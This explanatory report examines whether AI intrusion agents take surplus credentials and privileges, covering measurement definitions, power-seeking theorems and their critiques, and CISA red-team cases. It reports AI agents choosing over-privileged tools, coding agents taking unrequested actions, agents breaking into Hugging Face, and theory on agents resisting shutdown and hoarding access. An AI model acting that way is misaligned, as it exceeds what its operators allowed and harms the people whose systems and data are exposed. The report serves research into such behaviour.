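# Do AI Intrusion Agents Take More Credentials and Privileges Than Their Task Needs?

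## What it means to take more access than a task needs

An intrusion agent is an AI model, connected to tools such as a command line, that carries out the steps of a network break-in with little or no human direction. Security firms can run these agents against clients who have asked for a test, researchers run them on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks), and criminals can run them against anyone. Whoever runs the agent gives it an objective, such as a particular file or database. While pursuing it, the agent comes across passwords, keys and administrator rights, and may take more of them than the objective requires. Whether agents do this habitually is an empirical question, but "more than the objective requires" is ambiguous enough that two careful people can read the same log and report quite different figures.

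### From foothold to objective

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that supplies much of the security industry's vocabulary. It groups techniques under fifteen tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for performing an action, and only some of them are relevant here. Suppose an agent's objective is a payroll file on a company's internal file server.

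The agent begins with *initial access*, exploiting a weakness in, for instance, the company's public web server to get a foothold there. It then carries out *discovery*, working out what the machine can control and what is around it. The web server's account can't read the payroll file, so the agent needs another identity. *Credential access* is stealing account names, passwords and similar secrets. *Privilege escalation* is moving from an identity with fewer permissions to one with more, and *lateral movement* is using access to one system to enter another. The agent may repeat these steps several times before *collection*, when it gathers the data it came for.

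Any intruder normally takes some credentials and privileges, and an agent that took no credentials would usually fail to reach its objective. According to *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a glossary page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attackers can often enter and explore a network without special permissions but need higher ones to reach their objective, and they often have to pass through several systems and accounts on the way.

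The stages also don't always happen in a fixed order. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) scored several systems for penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's consent to find weak points) against a list of milestones. According to the paper, a tester may pursue lateral movement and higher privileges at the same time, and may find credentials at any stage. So a reviewer can't mark off a "credential phase" in a log and count any credentials taken outside it as excess.

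A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, token, cryptographic key or certificate. A privilege is something an identity may read, change or run. According to MITRE's *Credential Access* (2018), an attacker with a stolen credential assumes the account's identity and all of its permissions. An attacker who needs only one file therefore also gets the account's other permissions, which is much of why excess access is hard to measure.

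### Windows domains and Kubernetes clusters

A Windows domain is a group of machines and accounts that share one directory, Active Directory, which determines who may log in where. Its most powerful ordinary group is Domain Admins. Microsoft's *Appendix B* explains that this group belongs, by default, to the local administrators of every computer in the domain, so a domain administrator controls all of those machines. It advises that anyone should need membership only in emergencies or for certain domain-wide changes. Two other groups, Enterprise Admins and the built-in Administrators, start with somewhat different rights, but a member of any of the three can change the directory to join the others, and Microsoft advises treating all three as effectively equivalent.

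Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a pool of machines, the cluster. It runs them in units called pods and divides the cluster into compartments called namespaces. Programs need identities as people do, and Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes the non-human kind: every pod gets a service account, and by default Kubernetes also places that account's credentials inside the pod. An intruder who lands in a pod may thus hold a credential before looking for one. (It may be nearly worthless. The default account can do little beyond asking the cluster what services it offers.)

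Kubernetes can store the passwords and keys that programs use in objects called Secrets. Its documentation page *Secrets* warns that anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can use it to read any Secret in that namespace. The cluster administrator has the most access and controls every workload, as a domain administrator controls every Windows machine in a domain.

### The surplus as a set

Security engineers have a rule called *least privilege*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, says that a system should restrict each user or process to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". The rule is meant for people who grant access, but it can also be used to measure how much access someone takes beyond what their task needs.

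Let *A* be the set of access the agent obtained, and let *N* be the task need, the smallest set of access sufficient to reach the objective. The surplus access is *A* ∖ *N*, everything in *A* that is not in *N*. Its share is the size of the surplus divided by the size of *A*:

share = |*A* ∖ *N*| / |*A*|

Suppose the agent whose task is to get the payroll file finishes with nine credentials. It used three of them on its path to the file, each to get into the next machine or account. Two more belonged to backup accounts, which can often read files that ordinary accounts can't. Trying those two on the file server was therefore sensible, but the server refused both. The agent never tried the other four, which were clearly labelled: a password for the mail system, a key to cloud storage and two tokens for a code repository.

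| Credentials taken | Number | Surplus in hindsight | Surplus by what the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the path it used | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasonable attempts that failed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Never tried | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

Both figures are correct. In hindsight, only three of the nine credentials helped complete the task, so six were surplus. Judged by the information in the agent's inputs when it took them, only four were surplus, because the two backup passwords were part of a reasonable search.

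The hindsight figure is easier to compute, because the log records which credentials worked. But it is unfair to an agent that has to search. In an unfamiliar network, an agent will take some credentials that turn out not to help, and the hindsight figure counts all of them as surplus. *N* is also the smallest sufficient set, which may not match the path the agent used. If just one of the nine credentials would have opened the payroll file directly, the hindsight surplus rises to 8 of 9, even if nothing in the network revealed that shortcut.

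*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that judges a choice at the time the agent makes it. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks, none of them break-ins, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. A choice is over-privileged if the agent picks a higher-privilege tool while it still has a sufficient lower-privilege tool that it has not ruled out. This definition is easy to apply in the study because every tool could do the task alone. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked this, and the researchers kept 544 cases that passed.

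Nobody certifies the routes through a real network in that way, so someone has to read the log and decide which attempts were reasonable. A lenient reader can excuse any of them, because any password might help. A workable standard is that taking a credential is reasonable if the agent had a specific reason, at the time, to think it would open the next thing the agent needed. If the agent never tried the credential, that is only a clue that it had no such reason. If the mail password had been labelled with the file server's name, and the agent had got in another way first, taking the password would still have been reasonable.

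### Where counting goes wrong

Counting credentials gives the wrong result when one powerful credential can replace several ordinary ones. Suppose a domain administrator's password would also have opened the payroll file. That password would be the smallest sufficient set, because it is one credential rather than three. An agent that took only that password would have a surplus of zero, even though it would control every machine in the company. An agent that used the three ordinary credentials would have a surplus of 3 out of 3.

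*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools for email, shopping and file tasks. It avoids the problem by comparing privilege before number. Each tool has a level from 0, for observation only, to 4, for administrative or bulk control. The smallest sufficient set is the one whose highest level is lowest, and the number of tools only breaks ties. For the payroll file, this rule makes three ordinary credentials a smaller set than one administrator's password. The careful agent's surplus drops to zero, and the other agent's becomes 1 of 1.

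That fixes the ranking but leaves other problems. If the administrator's password is the only way in, the surplus is zero under either rule, yet the agent still controls everything. An agent can also hold access it never collected. Someone who may create pods in a Kubernetes namespace can read all its Secrets and, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, can also act with the rights of any service account there. A log of stolen passwords would show none of this access. A surplus figure should therefore be reported with the highest privilege the agent obtained and the agent's reach, meaning the systems and data that its access would let an intruder touch, whether or not the intruder does. Reach bears on the harm to others far more directly than a count of credentials does.

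A task may also have several smallest sets. If any one of Microsoft's three equivalent groups can open the payroll file, there are three smallest sets, each containing one group. An evaluator who lists only Domain Admins as the task need will wrongly record a surplus if the agent uses Enterprise Admins. The fair rule is to compare *A* with every smallest set and keep the lowest surplus. *FORTIS* doesn't obviously do this when agents choose a set of tools. Its formula allows for ties, but it counts any selection that includes a tool outside the reference set as over-privileged.

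Such choices strongly affect the results, so a rate is hard to interpret without its definition. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, used needlessly powerful tools in fewer than 10% of cases, while Li and colleagues found over-privilege in 56.0% of its tool selections. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ. The broad tools in *FORTIS* require fewer details, which makes them more convenient to use.

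### How the surplus came into the agent's hands

The agent in the example could have collected the four unused credentials in two ways. In incidental collection, an agent picks up surplus credentials in the same read as something it needs. The mail password, for example, may have been in the same settings file as a password the agent needed, so it could not read one without the other. In speculative collection, an agent takes surplus credentials on purpose because they might help later. The agent may have already had its route to the file server when it went to a separate store to fetch the repository tokens. Only speculative collection is strong evidence of an agent's tendencies, because incidental collection mostly depends on how untidily the victim stores its passwords.

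Incidental and speculative access can be hard to tell apart. In Kubernetes, a request to list Secrets returns the contents of all the Secrets it covers, according to the project's access-control guidance. An agent that doesn't know which Secret it needs may have little choice but to list them, and the others it receives are incidental. If the agent knows the name and lists them all anyway, it has chosen to read more broadly than it needed to, and the extra Secrets look speculative.

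Collecting access also differs from using it. The agent in the example held a password for the mail system but never logged in there, so it read nobody's mail. ATT&CK lists credential theft under one tactic and entry to another system under a different one. Yang and colleagues counted only use, because their agents had every tool from the start and collected no further access. A study of intrusion agents that counts only use will miss an agent that steals credentials and never uses them, while counting only collection won't distinguish that agent from one that opened every mailbox in the company.

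Whether an intruder is allowed to take access is also separate from whether its task needs that access. Hired and official intruders work under rules of engagement, the written limits on what they may touch, take and keep. *ScopeBench* (2026) consists of 30 web-security tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by crossing a boundary that its instructions forbid it to cross. An agent that reaches the goal therefore breaks its rules even if it takes only the access it needs. Conversely, rules of engagement may allow a tester to gather every password in a network when the objective requires only three.

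### What would show a habit

To show that an agent habitually takes more access than it needs, the evidence has to cover many occasions, including those when it could have taken surplus access and didn't. A single log with four surplus credentials shows only that an agent took them once. Even an incident as large as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows only how the agents behaved under one set of instructions.

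It is therefore better to count the runs in which an agent overreaches than the surplus credentials it takes. Suppose an agent needs three credentials in each of twenty runs. It takes exactly three in nineteen of them, but in the other it empties a password store and takes sixty. Nearly half of the credentials it took (57 of 117) are surplus, although it overreached in only one run.

The agent must also have had a narrower route that it could have known about. Otherwise, the extra access may just come from searching for a route that works. Timing helps to distinguish excess from search. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, in 544 cases, planting temporary faults such as connection errors in the low-privilege tools. The model chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 cases, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. This looks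 more like a reaction to setbacks, which are common in a network break-in, than a general tendency to seek privilege. Extra access is much stronger evidence of habit when the agent takes it after finding a working route or reaching the objective.

The test also should not reward the behaviour it measures. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* lists obtaining credentials or private data in any format as one milestone. That is a sensible way to score skill at penetration testing, but a developer who tuned an agent to such a score would be training it to collect credentials and data, and a large haul would then show that the agent was doing what it was trained to do.

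Instructions can also make an agent look more restrained. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI programming assistants that take actions nobody asked for, warns that when a prompt spells out the authorised scope, the test measures text matching instead of judgement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on a benchmark of 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs in which removing the explicit statement of scope raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. An agent may show restraint only when the prompt states the limits, so a good test includes runs with and without them.

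Finally, one model may have a habit that another lacks. Of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested, six overreached in more than 30% of cases and three in under 10%. The worst, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, overreached in 64.9%. The agents were doing ordinary tasks with tools they had permission to use, so these figures may not hold for break-ins. Evidence of the habit in intrusion agents would come from repeated runs on several networks with more than one model. In those runs, the agent would have to go out of its way to take extra access even though it could see a narrower route that was sufficient and no instruction or score favoured collecting more.

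## Theoretical reasons for and against collecting extra access

If a good test found that an agent goes out of its way to take credentials it has no use for, three explanations would be possible. The agent might collect access because access helps with almost any goal. It might be searching sensibly in a network it can only partly see, so that much of what it takes turns out not to matter. Or its training might have rewarded collection so often that it now collects whether or not this helps. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent does once it has a working route, or once detection becomes likely.

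### One means for many ends

The oldest argument concerns AI systems in general. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games, and it will try to break into other machines and steal resources. Omohundro argued that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

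The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026) quotes Bostrom's 2012 version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and then argues against it. Bostrom held that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He also held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so we can't assume that an intelligent agent will have modest aims.

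Administrator rights fit this description well. One agent's goal may be to get the payroll file, another's to get the company's source code, and a third's to shut down the mail system. A domain administrator's password would help all three. An intruder can also copy a password without using anything up, which is an advantage over Omohundro's physical resources.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

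Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of their argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent is in one of a finite number of states, picks an action and moves to another state with fixed probabilities. Each state carries a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward on average. Turner and colleagues fix the states and the possible moves between them, then examine which actions are optimal under most assignments of rewards.

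They define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward of the starting state, because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the figure finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only one draw. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

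The theorems require a symmetry in the layout. A "future" here is a record of how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. One state offers at least as many options as another if its set of futures *contains a copy* of the other's, meaning that swapping the labels on some pairs of states would turn every future available from the second state into one available from the first. The first state then has at least as much power for most reward functions. Similarly, if one branch of a fork contains a copy of the other, and the agent can reach the states on either branch only by choosing that branch, then taking the larger branch tends to be optimal. A looser condition is enough for a fully patient agent, which cares only about average reward in the long run, because only the places where it can end up matter.

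"Most reward functions" is defined here by taking any reward function, shuffling which state gets which reward, and counting how many shuffles make each branch better. Suppose the left branch leads to one final state, the right branch leads to a choice of two, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The 3 falls on the right in four of the six possible assignments, so a patient agent should go right in those four. With ten final states on the right, it should go right in ten cases out of eleven. Turner and colleagues note that this counts every shuffle equally, although some may be more likely in practice.

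For an intrusion agent, the right branch could be an administrator's password that opens ten servers, and the left an ordinary password that opens an eleventh. If someone had hidden the payroll file on one of the eleven at random, the administrator's password would open the right server ten times in eleven. But an agent that knows where the file is needs only the password for that server. If that is the ordinary password, the administrator's password doesn't help it reach the file.

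An agent that leaves a password alone can often come back for it, which is another reason a fork is a poor model of much credential collection. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most the range of possible rewards multiplied by (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if an agent can pick up or discard a password in one step, a patient agent gains almost no power by picking it up early. The case for taking it now is much stronger if the password may soon change or the agent may lose its foothold.

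Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results, but do not directly prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can fully observe, whereas an intruder sees only part of a network and a trained agent is rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise.

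Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who also co-wrote the original paper, later extended its result to decision-makers that are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision procedure that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained agents, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on, will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. This is still a claim about most settings, and it is a large assumption that a language model optimises its training reward.

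### Useful to have, but is it worth taking?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that we can't infer that an agent will pursue something just because it would be helpful. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, he writes, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery. Similarly, an agent sent for the payroll file has little reason to collect more credentials once it has a password that opens the file server.

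Gallow then tests the thesis formally by imagining an agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Every outcome has the same expected appeal to her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes another. Given any two options in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or a sequence of decisions, he finds some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to preserve her current desires. She also favours choices that allow more choices later. For example, if she can take a prize today or wait and choose from nine others, she takes today's only if she likes it better than all nine, which happens one time in ten.

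The bias towards further choices seems to be a reason to collect credentials, since any of them may give further access. But Gallow argues that Sia favours choices that *may* lead to more choices, even if they may also leave her with none, and that this isn't a bias towards power or resources in the ordinary sense. In one of his examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. If her desires are random, she will often play.

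A fair criticism of Gallow's one-off results is that the decisions involve nothing like a resource, which an agent acquires now to spend later, so they could hardly reveal a bias towards acquiring one. The sequential results partly address this, and in them Gallow does find an advantage to keeping options open. For credentials, the remaining dispute is mostly about effort, since copying an exposed password may take a single step, while becoming a billionaire takes years.

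Thorstad similarly distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An intrusion agent may likewise have been trained to respect limits that rule out taking every credential it finds.

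His case against the theorems goes back to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and the 2026 paper makes three objections. First, Turner and colleagues mainly show that agents would avoid being shut down, not that they would grab resources. Turner and colleagues labeled the step from avoiding shutdown to grabbing resources a conjecture, so this objection applies mostly to arguments others have built on their paper.

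Second, he argues that counting options leads to odd results. Suppose a designer adds a large, harmless set of connected states in which the agent only counts sheep. If the set is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there and staying. Either designers can easily fix the danger by adding such states, or a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike, so counting them separately was a mistake. Passwords raise the same problem. A store with a thousand passwords for identical, empty test machines adds a thousand options but would not help an agent find a payroll file.

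Finally, Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do from what it would do if its values were shuffled. In his example, he could help an old lady cross the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he puts on those four outcomes would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he came close to committing one. Developers don't pick rewards by shuffling them either. Elstner, in an online forum discussion, accepts that Turner's theorems concern a selection from many possible agents, but points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards particular trained agents. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions, because the extensions build on the same model.

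These objections are weaker against a modest claim about credentials than against the claim Thorstad is attacking, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that most people pursue some money and power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors. An agent that takes four unneeded passwords needs only a weak preference for more access, and neither Gallow nor Thorstad rules that out. But the theorems don't establish it either, because they don't account for the downside of taking a password when the agent already has a specific file to fetch.

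### When a credential is worth its cost

A simpler account leaves aside goals in general and asks whether taking a particular credential speeds up the present task. Let *p* be the chance that the credential helps and *S* the number of steps it would save if it did. Let *c* be the number of steps it takes to collect, *q* the chance that collecting it leads to detection, and *L* the loss if that happens, also measured in steps. Taking the credential pays when

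*pS* > *c* + *qL*

Suppose a credential takes one step to collect and has a 5% chance of saving 40 steps, for an expected saving of 2 steps. The agent should take it if detection would not set the agent back. But if there is a 2% chance of a detection that would set the agent back 200 steps, the expected loss is 5 steps, 4 from detection and 1 from collection, and the agent should leave the credential. With these figures, collection is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 0.5%.

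| Situation | *p* | *S* | Expected saving, *pS* | Cost, *c* + *qL* | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still searching, detection costs nothing | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Still searching, *q* = 0.02 and *L* = 200 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Working route with 4 steps left, detection costs nothing | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Objective reached, detection costs nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
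| Sixty credentials in one read, *q* = 0.02 and *L* = 200 | 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 5 | Yes |

The third and fourth rows show why timing matters. An agent with a working route has few steps left to save, and an agent that has reached its objective has none. At that point, even a credential that is very easy to get isn't worth taking unless the agent has another task to do.

The last row shows how a sensible agent can still finish with a large surplus. Suppose one read returns sixty unlabelled credentials, each with an independent 5% chance of saving the 40 steps. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, so the read is well worth the effort, even with the risk of detection. On average, only three of the sixty would help, so a reviewer counting in hindsight would typically find a surplus of at least 57.

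An agent can also overcollect by misjudging the odds. If it thinks a credential has a 20% chance of helping when the real chance is 5%, it expects to save 8 steps. That is more than the 5 steps needed to collect the credential, so it takes it. This is a search error, and better information about the network should make the agent take less.

The inequality includes only costs to the agent's task. If one of the sixty credentials opens a hospital's patient records, *c* and *L* don't include the risk to the patients unless someone adds it. An agent could therefore follow the rule and still take far more than its operator or anyone else would want.

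### Planning an attack with missing information

The inequality treats each credential separately, but an agent making a full plan also has to decide when to gather information and when to act on what it already has. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2011), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, model this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent doesn't know which state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these after every action, using what it observes. Gathering information is an action like any other, with a penalty, and the plan can mix network scans with attempts to break in.

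The same researchers developed the approach in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013). Earlier attack planners assumed a known network. Sarraute and colleagues point out that this required extensive preparation to reduce uncertainty before planning. A POMDP planner can skip gathering any information that isn't worth the effort.

For example, such a planner might hold a password that may open the file server and takes 2 steps to try. It could also spend 10 steps searching a password store, where it is certain to find a password that works, and 2 more steps using it. Searching first always takes 12 steps. If the planner is 90% sure of the password it has, trying that one first takes 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.2 steps on average. If it is only 10% sure, trying first takes an average of 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 steps, so it should search the store first. The two options take the same number of steps on average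 when the password has a one in six chance of working. A good planner therefore collects little when it has a promising credential, when attempts take few steps, or when nothing it could find would change its next action. It collects more when it knows very little and failed attempts take many steps.

These calculations are difficult for real networks. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the POMDP researchers had to split a network into separate problems with one target machine each, and that it was uncertain whether their method beat classical planning. Splitting the network is a particular problem for studying surplus access, because a credential found on one machine is often useful on another.

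Language models also don't necessarily make this kind of calculation. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that they cope with uncertainty by matching patterns. A program built around a language model probes the network, records what it finds and gives this text back to the model at later steps, and the model can disregard parts that no longer fit. The model could choose well without estimating *p* or *q*. But a model that relies on patterns may also repeat a familiar action where the reason for it no longer applies, which could create a habit.

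### How training could leave a habit

AI agents may collect extra access because they imitate human attackers. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, some of which describes break-ins step by step. If the attackers in these accounts routinely collect every password on a machine they have just taken over, a model could learn to do so as the next step without learning why. The attackers may have expected to need the passwords later or wanted to impress a client. To test this conjecture, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar models trained with and without such accounts.

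Reward is the other source, with a close parallel in a much simpler system. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. It came to pursue the keys as well as the chests, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had helped it open chests during training, so nothing had taught it to stop collecting them.

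Simulators for training intrusion agents can create the same conditions. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a highly simplified model of a company network in which software agents learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earns reward. According to Cyber Security News, each simulated machine has a value, and the possible results of an attack include leaked credentials, ownership of a machine and higher privileges. In a related framework, described in C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, an agent with the "Control" goal has to take over as many machines as possible and prioritises credential access, lateral movement and privilege escalation. The exercise ends when the agent has full control of every machine it can reach and control. None of this access is extra, because the task is to take over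 everything. If a developer sent the same agent to fetch one payroll file, its training would have given it little reason to stop at the access it needed.

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes rewards that are closer to the inequality above because they encourage progress and penalise costly actions. But if each new credential counts as progress, a small penalty for each action may not prevent hoarding.

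Thorstad doubts that the keys example carries over to language models. A model trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so when he asked. This is weak evidence about habits, because he tested what the model would say about a strategy rather than what it would do during a long task. The over-privilege that Li and colleagues measured in language-model agents shows that broad knowledge doesn't guarantee restraint, though it doesn't prove that the agents learned a habit in training. Thorstad's doubt is more convincing for the simulators, because their agents are usually small and specialised. A large language model would learn the habit from rewards only if its own developers used similar ones.

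### What each explanation predicts

A general drive, rational search, or a trained habit can each lead an agent to take all the passwords from a password store early in a break-in. These explanations differ more in the behavior they predict when circumstances change.

| Circumstance | General drive towards access | Rational search | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a working route | Still takes credentials with wide reach | Takes little | Still takes what training rewarded |
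| The agent has reached its objective | Takes more if it has further goals | Takes nothing | Still takes what training rewarded |
| Detection becomes more costly | Takes less | Takes less | Changes little, unless training penalised detection |
| Clear labels show what each credential opens | Takes the powerful ones | Takes only those likely to help | Changes little |
| Researchers compare models | Similar pattern in many capable models | Similar pattern when models have the same information | Pattern varies with training |

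An agent's response to detection risk is weak evidence of whether it has a drive to collect access or is searching rationally. An agent that wants access for later use also loses by being caught, so both explanations predict more restraint when the risk rises. For the same reason, an agent that takes a lot of access on a cyber range with no defenders may only be responding to the fact that detection has no consequences there.

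The agent's behavior after it reaches its objective is more informative, because extra access can no longer save a rational searcher any effort. The general drive clearly predicts continued collection only if the agent has a goal that outlasts the task. If its run ends when it delivers the file and it has no further aims, extra access is useless to it, and continued collection points to habit.

The kind of access an agent takes also helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose an agent has delivered the payroll file and can take either one domain administrator's password or sixty tokens for empty test machines. An agent with a general drive would take the password. An agent searching rationally would also take it if it knew that further work in the same network was likely enough, but would take neither if it knew no more work was coming. Only a habit learned from rewards for each credential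 captured would lead an agent to choose the sixty tokens.

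## What human red teams and human intruders collect

Professional testers and unsanctioned intruders provide a baseline for judging whether an agent takes too much. If an agent finishes a break-in with sixty passwords, a person doing the same job might have taken them too. The baseline is rough because these people often want more than one file and rarely publish a full list of what they took.

### How a red team works

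A red team is a group of testers who imitate a real attacker, with the organisation's consent, to find out whether its defenders would notice and respond. In the tests that the European Central Bank oversees, the testers copy the methods of attackers who pose a genuine threat to the bank being tested (ECB, 2025).

Only a few people at the organisation know about the test, and the defenders usually aren't among them. CISA, which runs red-team assessments for American organisations that ask for them, calls those who know "trusted agents". They can give the team its targets and confirm that a suspicious login came from the team, not a criminal.

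CISA's teams first try to avoid detection while they enter the network and work towards their targets, and later act in ways meant to be noticed. In the assessment described in CISA (2023), the team staged 13 events to provoke a response from the defenders, and ten drew no reported response. One type of event was creating an account and adding it to the Domain Admins group.

A red team may take some access just to see whether defenders respond. It also has to behave like the attackers it imitates, so if they hoard passwords, it has to hoard some too. Because red teams partly copy intruders, we shouldn't treat what they take as a separate measurement of how much access a break-in needs.

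### The domain administrator trophy

Testers have usually treated domain administrator rights as a trophy. These rights are useful for almost any objective, and a screenshot of them alarms executives who wouldn't follow a longer explanation. They also give testers a rough way to compare networks.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes how a team copied administrators' credentials from a client's Active Directory, and notes that gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual in most of the agency's engagements.

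The alternative is objective-led testing, in which the team and the client first agree on what an attacker would want to damage or steal. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing financial firms, works this way. In the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the targets are "flags", each tied to a function the firm can't do without. The team may well become domain administrator on the way to a flag, but that doesn't complete the test.

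The main argument against making administrator rights the goal of a test is that a bank wants to know whether an intruder could tamper with its payments, and a tester who controls the directory hasn't yet shown that. Tests also have a fixed length, so working to get administrator rights leaves less time for testing the payment system.

Seeking domain-wide access as a trophy can still be useful, because a team that goes straight for one flag could miss that the whole domain is open, and the next attacker may want something else. A client might reasonably pay to learn both whether the flag can be reached and whether the domain is open. But only pursuing a flag shows what access a particular objective needs, which is the baseline for judging surplus.

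### A team that controlled the domain and missed its target

In 2022 a large operator of critical infrastructure asked CISA for a red-team assessment. Over three months the team tried to get into "sensitive business systems", which the trusted agents identified as two specialised servers. The team tricked employees into running its files, moved from an employee's workstation to a badly configured server, and from there took over a domain controller, one of the machines that run the directory.

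It then copied the secrets of several privileged accounts, including those of domain administrators, and the key that the domain uses to sign its login tickets. The team could use that key to pose as any account in the domain. It also opened a server administrator's password manager, which held passwords for internal websites, firewalls, remote-access gateways and a second password store. It took the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use, but couldn't crack any.

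Even so, the team reached neither server. One required a second proof of identity, which the team couldn't supply, and the team ran out of time before it could carry out its plan for the other.

The surplus is hard to calculate because the team failed. Nothing it took was sufficient, so by a strict hindsight count all of it was surplus. It is more useful to ask which of the things it took helped it reach the three workstations it took over next to the target servers. The signing key helped throughout, and one privileged service account got the team into the servers that distribute software across the organisation. The firewall and gateway passwords do not appear in CISA's account of the route, so they look like surplus. But they were in the same password manager as everything else, so taking them was at least partly incidental.

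The 610 service accounts are the largest number in the advisory, but probably the weakest evidence that the team took more than it needed. CISA credits their strong passwords with slowing the team early in the test, when it was still looking for a way through the network. The team turned out to need none of the 610, but at the time any of them might have helped it get through.

The team used less access than it could have. It took over the system that manages the organisation's devices, which could have given it full control of every workstation connected to it, but it went after the three workstations close to its targets. To do this, it raised one account's permissions and restored them afterwards.

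### When surplus access becomes useful later

The assessment in CISA's November 2024 advisory also concerned critical infrastructure. The team got in through a backdoor that an outside tester had left on a web server during an earlier security exercise. From there it reached a shared file store containing the home directories of hundreds of users. It searched all of them for keys, passwords and other sensitive data, and found 61 private keys and the password of a domain account. Two of the accounts whose keys it found had full control of hundreds of servers.

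The team used these keys to move through the organisation's Linux machines to a management server, where it found another key that opened six sensitive business systems. About two weeks after getting in, the team also took over a Windows domain controller and copied the credentials of several domain, enterprise and server administrators. It did not need any of these administrator credentials to get into the six Linux systems.

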